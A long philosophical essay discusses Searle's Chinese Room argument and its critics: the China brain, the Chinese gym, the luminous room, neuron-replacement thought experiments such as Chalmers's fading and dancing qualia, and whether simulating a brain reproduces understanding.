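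Roger Penrose, the mathematical physicist, objected in 2002 to the idea of a "disembodied" understanding that accompanies the operator's work without affecting his own consciousness. To show how implausible he found this, he imagined a room the size of India, with Indians doing the processing. But if there is a mind in the water pipes, it has a body made up of the pipes, the water and the man, just as a chess program's body is whatever computer it runs on. We also shouldn't expect the operators to feel any effect, since Cole's neurons wouldn't. Penrose also believes that no computation can account for consciousness, because of Kurt Gödel's theorems on the limits of formal systems. If that is right, it counts against virtual minds whatever the operators feel.

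### A stadium, a nation and a gym

Examples like Penrose's India are older than the Chinese Room. In Dneprov's Soviet science fiction story *The Game* (1961), a Professor Zarubin invites the 1,400 delegates of a congress of young mathematicians to play a "purely mathematical game" at Lenin Stadium. Each player receives binary numbers from someone nearby, does a small calculation and passes on the result. According to the Stanford entry, they learn the next day that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian. The protagonist concludes that "even the most perfect simulation of machine thinking is not the thinking process itself".

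Philosophers devised similar examples in the 1970s, apparently independently, as objections to functionalism. In a 1974 talk at M.I.T., Lawrence Davis described a giant robot whose inner parts are offices full of people with telephones. If a functionalist theory of pain is true and the staff do their jobs properly, the robot is in pain, whatever the staff feel. Four years later Ned Block imagined the whole population of China connected by telephone. Each citizen has a list of numbers and calls all of them when his or her own phone rings. The callers say nothing, since only the pattern of calls matters. The lists are drawn up so that this pattern matches the firing of neurons in someone who is, for example, in pain. Block doubted that the nation as a whole would feel anything.

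Block was mainly interested in experiences such as pain, and though he doubted that the nation would have them, he was one of the first to press the systems reply against Searle. A person can consistently think that the nation would feel no pain but might understand Chinese. Searle cannot easily separate feeling from understanding, because he ties understanding to consciousness in his later work.

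Paul and Patricia Churchland had claimed that Searle's argument threatened only machines that manipulate symbols by rules, and that networks of simple units working in parallel, as neurons do, would escape it. Searle replied in 1990 with an example of his own, the Chinese gym. He imagined a hall full of men who speak only English and do the work of the network's units and connections. With the right adjustments, the hall would produce correct answers to Chinese questions. None of the men knows a word of Chinese, and Searle claims that the system as a whole has no way to learn what any Chinese word means.

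Copeland describes how the gym might work. The men pass one another plastic tokens, green for signals that encourage a unit to turn on and red for signals that discourage it. The number of tokens they pass represents the connection's weight. The output unit of the toy circuit, for example, would be a man who acts only when enough green tokens reach him. Each man has a list of whom to pass tokens to and how many, and while the network is learning, a trainer shouts changes to the lists.

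The gym is in one way a weaker example than the room, because each person in it does only a tiny share of the work. The man in the room ran the entire program, so one might have expected him to understand if anyone did. Churchland and Churchland find it irrelevant that no one in the gym understands Chinese, because no neuron in a person's brain understands English either, although the whole brain does.

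Copeland makes the same objection to both examples. He compares Searle's reasoning to an argument that a company has never sold pajamas to Korea because Bill, who cleans its offices, has never sold any. The conclusion may be true, but the fact about Bill does not support it. Copeland distinguishes this objection from the systems reply because he does not claim that the system understands. He agrees with Searle that a system running Schank's program would not understand.

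Searle answers this kind of objection by saying that shuffling symbols gives neither the man nor the whole room access to what the symbols mean. If this general principle is true, it covers the room, the pipes and the gym. But the examples were supposed to persuade us of the principle, and someone who thinks formal operations might produce understanding will find no reason in the gym example to change their mind.

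Searle also has an argument that doesn't need the gym. A single man could work through the network's steps one at a time, and Searle reasons that if the man would not understand Chinese just by doing the computations, neither would the network.

Copeland thinks Searle is ignoring his own advice about simulation here. Searle often points out that a computer simulation of a storm leaves nobody wet. Real storms do make people wet, so we can't conclude that something lacks a property just because a simulation of it does. Likewise, the network might understand even if the man's simulation of it understands nothing.

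This is a good objection to the claim that networks cannot think, but Searle does not quite make that claim. He allows that a big enough gym might have mental features that its members lack, and says only that this would have "nothing to do with computation". If the network understood Chinese and a step-by-step simulation of it did not, something other than the computation would explain the difference, just as water explains why only the real storm is wet. That would refute strong AI, but Searle first has to show that the simulation doesn't understand Chinese, and his evidence is again that the man doesn't understand it.

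The Churchlands also object that the hall is too small. They calculate that a fair simulation, with one person for each neuron and a "fleet-footed child" for each synaptic connection, would need at least 100 trillion people, or the populations of more than 10,000 earths. If someone did build such a system, with all its pathways faithfully copied from a human brain, they think we should assume by default that it would think, though they aren't certain because their theory of how brains work might be wrong. A defender of Searle can fairly ask why thinking should be the default for a crowd of this size. The Churchlands answer that it would be a working brain, although a large, slow and oddly made one.

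### The luminous room

To show that Searle's examples prove little, the Churchlands also compare his argument with a parallel one about light. They imagine someone making this argument soon after 1864, when James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves.

| Searle's argument | The argument against Maxwell |
|---|---|
| Programs are formal. | Electricity and magnetism are forces. |
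| Minds have contents. | The essential property of light is luminance. |
| Form alone is not enough for content. | Forces alone are not enough for luminance. |
| So programs are not enough for minds. | So electricity and magnetism are not enough for light. |

To support the third premise, Maxwell's critic describes a man in a dark room who pumps a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell's theory, the moving magnet sends out electromagnetic waves, so the room should be luminous, yet it is pitch-black. But the man moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10^15, so the waves are far too long and weak for human eyes to see. The critic is wrong about light, even though his premise sounds obvious and anyone can see that the room is dark.

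Churchland and Churchland agree with Searle that the original Chinese Room does not understand Chinese. But they deny that he can conclude from our intuitions about the room that no manipulation of symbols could ever produce understanding. People once found it inconceivable that sound could be waves in the air or that living things could be made of lifeless matter. The Churchlands think only research can show which features of a system matter for understanding.

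Searle replies that the two cases differ. Physicists explain light by the causal powers of electromagnetic radiation, which they had to discover. Formal symbols, he argues, have no causal powers except to bring about the next step when a machine runs the program, so 0s and 1s have no hidden physical properties for future research to uncover. If the Churchlands mean the hardware, Searle grants that it has causal powers. His own computers give off heat and a humming noise, and he sees no logical reason why a computer couldn't also give off consciousness, though he considers the idea scientifically out of the question. But strong AI holds that the hardware doesn't matter, so its defenders cannot appeal to such effects.

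This reply is effective against anyone who thinks that an abstract program, apart from any machine, has a mind, but less effective against defenders of the brain simulator. In the water-pipe example, real water runs through real valves, and what happens at one connection affects others. The defenders think that understanding depends on how such events are organized, and that pipes and neurons could share this organization. Searle leaves out their view when he offers a choice between abstract symbols and particular hardware.

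In another argument, Searle imagines that the man in the room gets bored and decides to treat the Chinese symbols as moves in a chess game, while a woman looking through the window reads them as stock market predictions. He asks whether the system then has a Chinese meaning, a chess meaning or both. He thinks there is no limit to the interpretations people could assign, and infers that the symbols have no meaning of their own.

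A neurologist could likewise treat the firings of a Chinese speaker's neurons as a code for chess moves, and the speaker would go on thinking about hamburgers. A process may have a meaning of its own even if outsiders can interpret it in many ways. Searle would say that the brain has such a meaning and the symbols don't, but he needs some other reason for treating them differently.

The comparison with light has a weakness that Searle doesn't mention. A physicist can detect the long waves in the dark room with an antenna, but there is no comparable instrument for understanding, and it is unclear what anyone could measure to find out whether the water pipes understood Chinese. The Churchlands are right that an appearance of darkness proves little, but better evidence may be harder to find than they suggest.

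### How long the man would take

The man in the luminous room pumps his magnet too slowly to produce visible light, and the man with the pipes is even more absurdly slow. The Churchlands put the number of neurons in a human brain at 10^11, averaging more than 1,000 connections each, which gives about 10^14 synapses. If each synapse passes on one signal per second and the man needs one second to turn a valve, he must turn 10^14 valves to reproduce one second of brain activity. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so this would take him roughly 3.2 million years.

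More operators would speed things up. If they could divide the work perfectly, one second of brain activity would take:

| Operators, each turning one valve a second | Time needed |
|---|---|
| 1, as in Searle's example | about 3.2 million years |
| 1,400, as in Dneprov's stadium | about 2,300 years |
| 1 billion, roughly China when Block wrote | about 28 hours |
| 100 trillion, the Churchlands' estimate for a fair gym | 1 second |

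In practice the operators couldn't divide the work perfectly, because many firings depend on earlier ones. If the simulated second includes a chain of 100 firings, each dependent on the one before, even 100 trillion operators will need at least 100 seconds.

Daniel Dennett thinks speed matters to intelligence. According to the Stanford entry, he argued in "Fast Thinking" (1987) that a creature is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is, if it can't work out the relevant features of a changing environment in time to fend for itself. The man and his pipes fail this standard, because they would take far longer than the questioner's lifetime to produce the first stroke of an answer about the hamburger.

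Maudlin disagrees, holding that even extreme slowness violates no necessary condition on thinking or consciousness. The Stanford entry adds that meeting extraterrestrials who processed information a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. Dennett's standard also depends on the environment. If the questioner were as slow as the pipes, and the world changed no faster, the pipes would keep up. It would be strange if they came to understand Chinese because everything around them had slowed down. Dennett seems to be right about practical intelligence, but Searle's argument concerns understanding, and Maudlin seems to be right about that.

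Searle agrees with Maudlin on this point. According to the Churchlands, he insists that speed is irrelevant and that a slow thinker would still be a thinker, so he can't argue that the pipes fail to understand because they are slow. But their slowness may still affect how we judge them. Pinker argues that in the original room, Searle slowed the computations down until we no longer recognize them as understanding, much as the man with the magnet produces waves too slow for us to see.

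At one valve a second, the man would turn about 2.5 billion valves in 80 years. That would simulate 25 millionths of a second of brain activity, less time than a single nerve impulse, which lasts about a thousandth of a second. Someone who watched him all his life would see no sign of understanding, but would also see none in 25 millionths of a second of a real Chinese speaker's brain activity.

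## Replacing a brain's neurons one at a time

Arguments about whether the water pipes understand Chinese tend to end in conflicting intuitions. Several of Searle's critics therefore start with a living Chinese speaker, who certainly understands the language, and imagine replacing her neurons one at a time. If the final system understands nothing, her understanding must have disappeared during the process, and Searle's defenders have to explain how.

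An artificial part that replaces a neuron also has to do more than simulate it. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but the part must have real effects on the neurons around it, or the brain will stop working.

### Haugeland's demon

In his 1980 comment on Searle's article, John Haugeland imagined a woman who speaks Chinese and whose neurons have a thin coating that prevents them from firing. "Searle's demon," who understands only English, does the work of her neurotransmitters by stimulating the neurons as if the firing had taken place. Haugeland argued that the woman would still understand Chinese, although the demon, rather than her neurons, now had the right causal powers. Searle used this term for whatever in the brain's workings produces mental states.

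Searle called this argument "genuinely original" in the same issue and accepted most of it. He agreed that the woman understands Chinese, and objected only that her neurons do have the right causal powers but need some help. If someone had to massage his head to wake him up, he said, it wouldn't follow that his brain lacks the capacity for consciousness. He added that a "simulation" will reproduce the brain's effects if it works at a low enough level to reproduce the causes rather than just describe them.

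This is a large concession. The demon takes part in every step of the woman's thinking and knows no Chinese, yet Searle still accepts that she understands the language. So he can't treat the ignorance of the man at the valves as decisive. He can still point out that the woman, unlike the waterworks, has real neurons, but that raises the question of how many she could lose and still understand Chinese.

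Steven Savitt extended the example in a 1982 comment on the brain simulator reply, and Searle responded to him and other critics in *The Chinese room revisited* (1982). If one of the woman's neurons dies, the demon can work out when it would have fired and stimulate its neighbors at the right moments. He can do the same for each neuron that dies after it. Once all of them have died, he is calculating everything himself and stimulating only the nerves that lead to her muscles. He is then doing much the same thing as the man with the imaginary pipes, and Searle denies that this produces any understanding.

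Searle's remark about reproducing causes suggests how he might tell these cases apart. When a dead neuron has living neighbors, the demon stimulates them. When two connected neurons have both died, the demon has no cell to stimulate and only records that a signal would have passed between them. As the dead region grows, the demon keeps more records and stimulates fewer cells. On this view the woman's understanding should dwindle, so Searle must explain what she is like when she has lost half of it.

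### Pylyshyn's chips and Otto's neurons

In a 1980 comment quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn imagined engineers replacing more and more of your brain cells with computer chips, each programmed to keep the same inputs and outputs as the cell it replaced. He wrote that you would probably go on speaking exactly as you do now, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". Pylyshyn meant this as an absurd consequence of Searle's view, which he took to tie intentionality to a particular material.

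Searle replied that he had never claimed to prove that chips could not have intentionality. He considers it an empirical question whether doctors repairing a damaged brain could use silicon to do what its electrochemistry did. The chips would need causal powers equivalent to the brain's, and running the right program would not guarantee those powers. He thinks water pipes and toilet paper clearly lack such powers, but he calls this an empirical claim too.

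Searle can therefore agree that Pylyshyn's speaker goes on meaning what she says, as long as the chips' physical properties, and not their program, explain why. To refute him, an argument has to extend beyond silicon chips to the systems he rules out, such as pipes or a man with a rulebook.

In the Stanford entry, David Cole imagines that a disease disables one neuron in the brain of a man called Otto. Surgeons install an artificial neuron, or "synron", beside it. Searle controls the synron by radio from the Chinese Room, though neither he nor Otto knows this. When Otto's other neurons stimulate the synron, a light goes on in the room. Searle then follows his program to work some valves and switches, which makes the synron release neurotransmitters as the disabled neuron once did. As the disease spreads, Searle takes over more and more neurons. Cole asks whether Otto will notice, and if so,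 when and why.

Nobody would say that Otto stops understanding English after the first operation, or that Searle has to understand Otto's thoughts to keep them going. But Otto could probably have lost that neuron altogether without harm, so the first operation proves little. The later stages are harder to picture because Searle, like the man at the valves, would be far too slow to keep up unless Otto's brain slowed down to match him. Cole also only asks questions about the case, and drawing a conclusion from it requires an argument about the middle stages, when Otto has lost many but not all of his neurons.

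### Fading qualia

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) makes such an argument, but about conscious experience rather than understanding. Qualia are the qualities that experiences have for the person having them, such as the look of red or the throb of a headache. Chalmers defends the "principle of organizational invariance", according to which two systems with the same functional organization, in corresponding states, have the same kind of experiences.

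A functional organization consists of components, the states each can be in, and how those states depend on earlier states and on inputs. The toy circuit described earlier has three components with two states each, and a rule for when the output fires. For the principle to apply, two systems must match in enough detail to determine what each can do and is disposed to do. Chalmers thinks a neuron-for-neuron match is probably enough in the brain.

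His first argument starts from the opposite view and tries to show that it has implausible consequences:

1. Suppose that a silicon system with the same organization as a conscious person has no experience.
2. Surgeons could turn the person into such a system by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job, so that the organization never changes.
3. Somewhere in this series, experience must either vanish suddenly or fade gradually.
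4. It is very unlikely to vanish suddenly.
5. If it fades, someone in the middle of the series is conscious and rational but wrong about almost everything he experiences.
6. It is very unlikely that there could be such a person.
7. So the supposition is probably false, and the silicon system has experiences.

The first chip needs transducers, devices that convert electrical signals and chemical ions into digital signals and back. Once chips have replaced two neighboring neurons, a digital connection can replace the transducers between them. By the end of the series, biochemistry has no essential role in the brain.

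If experience vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron would end it. A surgeon could then make a person's whole field of experience blink on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth, and might even trace the change to a few molecules inside the neuron. Small causes sometimes have large effects in nature, but Chalmers answers that the quantities involved still pass through the values in between, which here would mean that experience fades.

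To show what fading would involve, Chalmers imagines Joe, a man halfway through the series, at a basketball game. The bright red uniforms look tepid pink to him, the shouting crowd sounds like a distant rumble, and his headache feels like the mildest twinge. But because his brain has the same organization as a normal one, he exclaims at the vivid colors and complains about the noise. He also judges that he is having vivid experiences, if judging is a matter of how his brain functions. When people fall asleep, their abilities fade along with their experience, whereas Joe can still tell apart shades of red that look the same to him.

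Some patients who have gone blind insist that they can see, so people can be badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers replies that these patients' reasoning is impaired, while Joe reasons as well as anyone. He also distinguishes his argument from the puzzle in which removing one grain at a time never seems to stop a heap of sand from being a heap, which depends on the lack of a sharp line. Chalmers accepts that there may be no sharp line between conscious and unconscious systems, but he objects to what the people in between would be like.

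The sixth premise is the weakest. All our evidence that rational people judge their own experiences correctly comes from people with brains made of neurons. Someone who thinks silicon can't support experience already expects the all-silicon person to report experiences she doesn't have, and won't be astonished if such reports become unreliable halfway through the replacement. Chalmers finds Joe stranger than the all-silicon person because Joe is conscious but wrong about his own experiences, while she would not be conscious at all. But being surprising doesn't make Joe impossible, and Chalmers himself says that he is arguing about plausibility and has no proof.

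A similar argument applies to understanding. Halfway through the operations, a Chinese speaker would still explain the hamburger story correctly and believe that she understood it, even if she understood only part of it. People often overestimate what they understand and tend to find out when they can't answer a question, but she would never find out, because she would still answer correctly.

Searle also has a particular reason to trust what people say about their own understanding, since his original argument relies on the man in the room being right that he understands no Chinese. Searle could reply that the man has a normal brain and the woman doesn't, but he would then have to explain why chips that leave her reasoning intact should make her wrong about what she understands.

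### Dancing qualia

Even if Joe's experiences don't fade, they might change into something else. A silicon system might see blue where people see red, and the people in between might see purple without being wrong about how vivid or varied their experiences were. Chalmers therefore has a second argument, which he considers stronger:

1. Suppose that a person sees red, and a silicon system with the same organization, looking at the same apple, sees blue.
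2. Divide the series between them into ten equal steps. Ten unnoticeable changes can't turn red into blue, so at least one step must make a noticeable difference.
3. Take a person just before that step, and install in her head the silicon circuit that the step would have added, with a switch between it and the neurons that do the same job.
4. When she flips the switch, her experience changes noticeably, and when she flips it back, the old experience returns.
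5. Because the two circuits do the same job, she notices nothing, even if she flips the switch repeatedly and pays full attention.
6. It is extremely implausible that a rational, attentive person could miss such a change, so the supposition is probably false.

The argument also applies if the silicon system has no experience at all, but then the colors would switch between vivid and faint. The steps must be fairly small, because a switch that replaced half the brain might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience of her own to compare.

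Chalmers adds that the molecules in our brains change constantly without affecting how the neurons function. If such details could alter experience, he argues, our own qualia might be dancing all the time. Searle can reply that experience depends on the electrochemistry all working neurons share, and that replacing a few molecules in a neuron is a much smaller change than replacing the neuron with a chip.

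In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) disputes the sixth premise. He thinks that if exactly the same signals reach the front of the brain before and after the switch, it is not at all absurd that introspection would miss a real difference in experience. This seems right as far as it goes, because people notice a change by comparing what they see now with what they saw a moment ago, and the circuit guarantees that the comparison comes out the same.

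For the same reason, running the experiment would settle little. Chalmers predicts that he would report a constant shade of red and become more convinced of his view, and that others would find the evidence hard to dispute. But he would give the same report whether or not his experience had changed, so the report wouldn't show which had happened.

The switch also requires both circuits to run at the same speed. A man turning one valve a second would be too slow to replace neurons in a working brain. Chalmers suggests slowing down or speeding up one system until the two match, and concedes that this leaves open whether the change of speed could alter experience. He thinks it would be arbitrary if speed affected experience when nothing else about the material did.

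### From a brain to a single operator

The argument has to go beyond silicon to challenge Searle's verdict on the room and the pipes. Chalmers first replaces each neuron with a homunculus, a tiny person who does that neuron's job. People of normal size outside the head, with radio links to the body, would also work. The result is much like Block's example, in which people control a robot by telephone. The homunculi then take over one another's tasks, keeping written records of each component's state, until one of them does all the work.

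| Stage | What holds each neuron's state | What produces the next state |
|---|---|---|
| Brain | a neuron | signals from other neurons |
| Silicon brain | a chip | signals from other chips |
| Many homunculi | a homunculus | messages from other homunculi |
| One homunculus | a written record | the homunculus, who reads and updates the records |

The last stage is Searle's room with a brain simulation in place of Schank's program. Chalmers argues that if the marks on paper preserve the brain's causal organization, the system will have experiences. He doesn't expect the homunculus to have them, because it is only "a sort of causal facilitator". His view agrees with the virtual mind reply, and it also gives a reason to think that the extra mind exists, which Cole's example of the Chinese and Korean answerers did not.

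Searle could object to the first homunculi, but he would again have to choose between sudden loss and fading. He has a better objection to the step where one homunculus takes over the work of two. While two homunculi work side by side, one acts on the other. Once one does both jobs, the two states are marks on paper, and the first mark affects the second only because the homunculus reads it and writes the next one. Fodor had a similar complaint about the man in the room. Whether the marks preserve the brain's organization depends on what counts as implementing a program. If they don't, the series ends with a crowd of people and never reaches the single operator.

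Even if Chalmers's argument succeeds completely, it does not establish everything that strong AI claims. He concludes that the right organization is enough for experience as a matter of natural law, much as mass is enough for gravity, and leaves open whether experience is anything more than organization. Searle described strong AI in 1980 as the view that intentionality is nothing more than running the right program. If Chalmers's law holds and extends to understanding, Searle is wrong that the pipes understand nothing, but he could still be right that understanding differs from running a program.

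### Searle's three outcomes

Searle took up the replacement of neurons himself in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992). He imagines doctors implanting silicon in your deteriorating brain, and allows three outcomes:

1. Your experience and behavior both continue as before.
2. Your experience shrinks while your behavior continues.
3. Your experience continues while your behavior fails, until you are paralyzed.

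Chalmers expects the first outcome. Searle is willing to consider it, which fits his view that only research can show what silicon can do. Chalmers sets the third aside because chips that cause paralysis have not preserved the brain's organization, so the case is not evidence about systems that do preserve it. He and Searle disagree over the second outcome.

In the second outcome, as Chalmers quotes it, the doctors hold up a red object and ask you what you see. You want to cry out that you are going totally blind, but you hear your own voice say, completely out of your control, that you see a red object. Your experience eventually shrinks to nothing, and nobody else can tell. Unlike Joe, who is mistaken about his experience, you know that you are going blind, but this knowledge has no effect on what you do.

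Chalmers objects that there is "no room in the system" for these new thoughts. Suppose the doctors have so far replaced only the part of your brain that handles vision. The chips send the same signals as the old neurons did, so your remaining neurons fire exactly as they would have if you had seen the red object normally. Those firings used to accompany the thought that you were seeing something red, and now they are supposed to accompany panic about losing your sight. The panic can't come from the chips either, because in this outcome the chips produce no mental states.

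Searle's belief that neurons cause mental states makes the difficulty worse for him. Removing neurons might explain why some of your experiences stop, but it doesn't explain why you begin to have new thoughts, or why these are just the thoughts a sensible person would have on going blind.

The story is consistent. A believer in souls could say that the soul notices the loss and despairs while the brain keeps working as before. Searle rejects that kind of dualism, but he might suppose that the chips alter nearby neurons in some way that never affects their firing, and that this alteration causes the panic. The panic would then have a physical cause, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence that it was also justified.

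Searle's example would be better if the patient's experience faded without his panicking. The patient would then be like Joe, who loses his experiences and never realizes it. This is coherent, and how believable it is depends on how far we should trust people's judgments about their own experience after such an operation. Pylyshyn's example needs the same correction. He wrote that the speaker's words would become mere noises to her, but someone who suddenly heard herself making noises would be startled, and her remaining neurons have no way to register the surprise.

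### Can anything else do a neuron's work?

All these cases assume that something other than a neuron can do everything a neuron does. Besides passing on signals, neurons strengthen and weaken their connections, respond to hormones and release chemicals that can affect many cells at once. If a chip leaves out anything that matters to how the brain works, the organization changes and the argument no longer applies.

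Chalmers is not worried by practical obstacles, such as a lack of space in the skull. He notes that people already have artificial limbs and sees no reason in principle why they could not have artificial neurons. If other brain cells, such as glial cells, turn out to matter, the surgeons can replace those too. He also considers that silicon might be unable to do a neuron's job, perhaps because no computation can reproduce it. In that case no silicon system could have the brain's organization, but the principle of organizational invariance would still be true of any system that could.

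This protects the principle but limits its use. Mogensen points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could hold even if only systems made of neurons, glia and the like can be conscious, because the laws of nature may not allow other materials to have the organization that consciousness requires. In that case, the principle would be true but would not help anyone build a mind out of silicon or water pipes.

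The chance that a chip could replace a neuron depends on how much of the neuron's chemistry is part of its function. If a neuron's job is only to turn incoming signals into outgoing ones at the right times, many materials might work. If the job includes handling particular molecules inside the cell, the only exact replacement might be another living cell. By Chalmers's standard, a chip may leave out any chemistry that makes no difference to what the person can do. A critic who demands a closer match needs some reason to think that details with no effect on what a person does or says could affect whether she understands Chinese.

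Searle can't easily use this objection in his answer to the brain simulator reply, because he stipulates that the water pipes have the formal structure of a Chinese speaker's brain. If no other material could have that structure, his example would be impossible, and we could learn nothing about strong AI from our reactions to it.

### From chips to software

The chips in these examples are physical objects that exchange signals with real neurons, whereas the brain simulator reply is about a program. On an ordinary computer, each simulated neuron is a set of numbers in memory, and a processor updates these numbers in turn. One simulated neuron affects another only in the sense that the processor reads one number and then changes a second.

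Chalmers wants his conclusion to cover software. In the unpublished draft *Yet Another Objection to Fading and Dancing Qualia*, Aides reports that Chalmers thinks the right kind of computation will have a mind. In the series of cases from the brain to the room, the closest to a computer running software is the single homunculus, who uses written records much as a processor uses memory. Anyone who accepts that the homunculus and its records have experiences has little reason to deny that the computer does. But this is also the stage where it is least clear that the brain's organization has survived.

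One could try to avoid the homunculus by putting the computer inside the brain. Suppose that chips already make up a tenth of a Chinese speaker's brain. Engineers install a computer that calculates what all these chips would do and sends the same signals to the surrounding neurons, and they add a switch between the chips and the computer. When she switches to the computer, she notices nothing and goes on talking about hamburgers. If it is implausible that her experience could change without her noticing, then her experience should be the same with the computer as with the chips.

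This reasoning creates a problem for Chalmers because it would work equally well for a device with nothing like the organization of the neurons it replaces. Instead of simulating the chips, the engineers could install an immense table that lists the right output for every possible history of inputs, like the complete set of recordings for the toy circuit. The rest of her brain would receive the same signals, so again she would notice nothing. If her failure to notice shows that her experience is unchanged, then the fine-grained organization of that tenth of her brain doesn't matter to her experience. If it doesn't show this for the table, it doesn't show it for the computer either, and defenders of the brain simulator need some other reason to think that the program preserves what matters.

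## Whether simulating a brain reproduces what matters about it

Searle objects that the brain simulator is "simulating the wrong things about the brain". In his view, it copies the pattern of neuron firings but not their causal properties, in particular their ability to produce intentional states. He thinks the water pipes show that a system can have the pattern without the ability. His critics don't accept that the pipes lack this ability, so it matters whether he has other reasons for separating it from the pattern.

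### Fires, rainstorms and milk

Searle's best-known reason is a set of comparisons with other simulations. Nobody expects a computer simulation of a storm to leave anyone wet, a simulation of a five-alarm fire to burn down the neighborhood, or simulations of lactation and photosynthesis to produce milk and sugar. Searle asks why anyone would suppose that a simulation of understanding understands anything. He calls this confusing simulation, which reproduces the formal structure of a process, with duplication, which reproduces its effects.

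The comparisons support an argument along these lines:

1. A computer simulation of a biological process can have the formal structure of that process without yielding its products.
2. Understanding is a product of a biological process in the brain, as milk is a product of one in the breast.
3. So a computer simulation of the brain can have the brain's formal structure without yielding understanding.

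This conclusion would be enough to refute strong AI, which allows no exceptions. But the argument depends on the comparison with milk. Someone can agree that brains produce understanding and still doubt that they do so the way glands produce milk. Milk is a substance, and a liquid with the wrong ingredients isn't milk, however it was made. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pylyshyn complained that Searle treats intentionality as a substance "secreted by the brain".

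Treating understanding as a secretion is a little unfair to Searle's later view, which the same entry quotes. He describes conscious states as higher-level features of the brain caused by lower-level processes in it, and such features don't have to be secretions. But some features of a thing depend on its material, as a rope's strength depends on its fibers, and others depend only on how its parts are arranged, like a reef knot, which can be tied in hemp or nylon. Calling understanding a feature of the brain leaves open which kind it is.

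### Simulations that are the real thing

For some processes, a good enough simulation is an instance of the process. If a program simulates a clerk adding up a bill digit by digit, the total is correct and the customer can pay it. A computer that simulates an older computer can run the older one's games.

The Stanford entry mentions people who walk on artificial legs, and artificial hearts, which we could call either simulations of hearts or real hearts made of a different material. These examples give strong AI little support. An artificial heart works because it pumps blood, which a computer model of a heart doesn't do. Such devices show that another material can do a biological job, which Searle never denied.

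According to the Stanford entry, Chalmers argued in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that a simulation of something is the real thing when being that thing is an "organizational invariant", a property that depends only on a system's functional organization. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012, written in 1993), he applies this idea to digestion. A workstation could carry out whatever computation a stomach does without digesting anything, so the computation isn't what makes the stomach's activity digestion. But he claims that anything implementing the right computation has a mind. He admits that this is controversial, and the principle can't settle it, because to apply it to understanding, we would already have to know whether a system with a brain's organization but a different material understands.

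One reason to class understanding with calculation is that we recognize understanding largely by what people can do. Someone who understands the hamburger story can draw conclusions from it, answer questions about it and notice if a later sentence contradicts it. These abilities seem to depend on how one state leads to another. According to the Stanford entry, Margaret Boden made a similar point in 1988, writing that the information-bearing functions the brain's biochemistry supports are what matter from a psychological point of view, not the biochemistry itself. Chalmers's fading qualia argument would add another reason if it extends from experience to understanding.

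Searle thinks intentionality is as likely as lactation to depend on the specific biochemistry of its origins. In people it surely does depend on biochemistry. But so does our ability to do arithmetic, which alcohol impairs, and it doesn't follow that only something with our biochemistry can do arithmetic.

Searle's better answer is to deny that computers really calculate. He expects his opponents to say that brains and computers both process information, while fires and rainstorms don't. He replies that a person who works out a sum knows what the numerals stand for, but a computer that prints "4" when someone types "2 plus 2 equals" doesn't know that "4" means four. If processing information requires such knowledge, the computer doesn't do it. If it only requires taking something in, transforming it and putting something out, then typewriters, stomachs and hurricanes do it too, and the computer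 isn't especially like a brain. According to the Stanford entry, the philosopher Fred Dretske agreed with Searle about adding machines in 1985, holding that people do the adding and use the machines to do it.

Searle is too quick to compare the computer with a stomach. Both can process information in the weak sense and still do it very differently. Defenders of the brain simulator claim that it shares with a Chinese speaker's brain a particular and enormously complicated organization that no stomach has. Searle's point about the numeral is harder for them to answer. If adding requires knowing what numbers are, then calculation is no longer an uncontroversial example of a process whose simulation is the real thing.

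The comparisons with milk and arithmetic don't settle whether a program that simulates understanding actually understands. But Searle's comparisons do show that a program doesn't necessarily have a mind just because it simulates a brain perfectly.

The Stanford entry raises a puzzle about evolution for anyone who sides with Searle. Natural selection favors useful behavior. If a creature could behave just as well with simulated understanding, it is hard to see why real understanding evolved. Searle could answer that formula can also feed a baby, but that doesn't make it puzzling that mammals evolved milk, which their bodies had a way to make. Likewise, understanding may be how brains, given what they are made of, came to produce clever behavior, even if a machine could produce the same behavior in another way.

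### What a running program can cause

Searle's other reason is his claim that formal properties have no causal powers except the power to produce the next formal state when the machine is running. He also used this claim against the Churchlands' luminous room.

Searle's conclusion that programs aren't sufficient for minds is true of programs in the abstract, but that doesn't count against strong AI, which is about running programs. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, points out that a program lying on a shelf can't even add 2 and 2. He suspects that some people find Searle's conclusion obvious because they are thinking of programs in this abstract sense. A running program is a physical process in a physical object. Programming an object changes which of its states lead to which others, and Dennett writes that this "is precisely what could give something a mind".

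Chalmers made fun of the step from "formal" to "powerless" in a parody, which the Stanford entry gives roughly like this:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not enough for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. So implementing a recipe is not enough for making a cake.

It is a mistake to argue that following a recipe can't produce a cake because recipes are only syntax. The premise is about the text on the page, but the conclusion is about what happens when someone bakes. Searle's three-premise argument has the same fault if "programs" means texts in the premises and running machines in the conclusion.

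The parody has a weakness too because, unlike a recipe, a program doesn't specify ingredients. A cook who follows every step of a cake recipe but uses sand instead of flour and butter will not get a cake. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, makes a related point about valve lifters, the parts that raise the valves in an engine. Engineers can make them from many materials, but a weak photon can't be one because it can't supply the energy to lift a valve. A computational description sets hardly any physical standard of this kind. It requires enough distinguishable states, with the right connections among them and with whatever stores the data. So the success of recipes gives us little reason to expect that running a program will produce anything more than the right sequence of states.

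### The same program in different materials

Searle can therefore restate his claim without confusing programs with texts. He grants that every machine has causal powers of its own. But he considers these irrelevant to the program, because Searle thinks we can always run the same program on something that lacks them. Written out, the argument is:

1. If running a certain program is enough for understanding, then everything that runs it understands.
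2. The only causal powers that everything running it must share are the powers to pass from one state to the next as the program prescribes.
3. Those powers are not enough for understanding.
4. So running the program is not enough for understanding.

The toy circuit shows why the second step is plausible. An engineer could build the circuit from neurons, chips or water pipes. The neurons would release chemicals, the chips would warm up and the pipes might drip, but all three versions only need to turn the output on when both inputs are on and keep it off otherwise.

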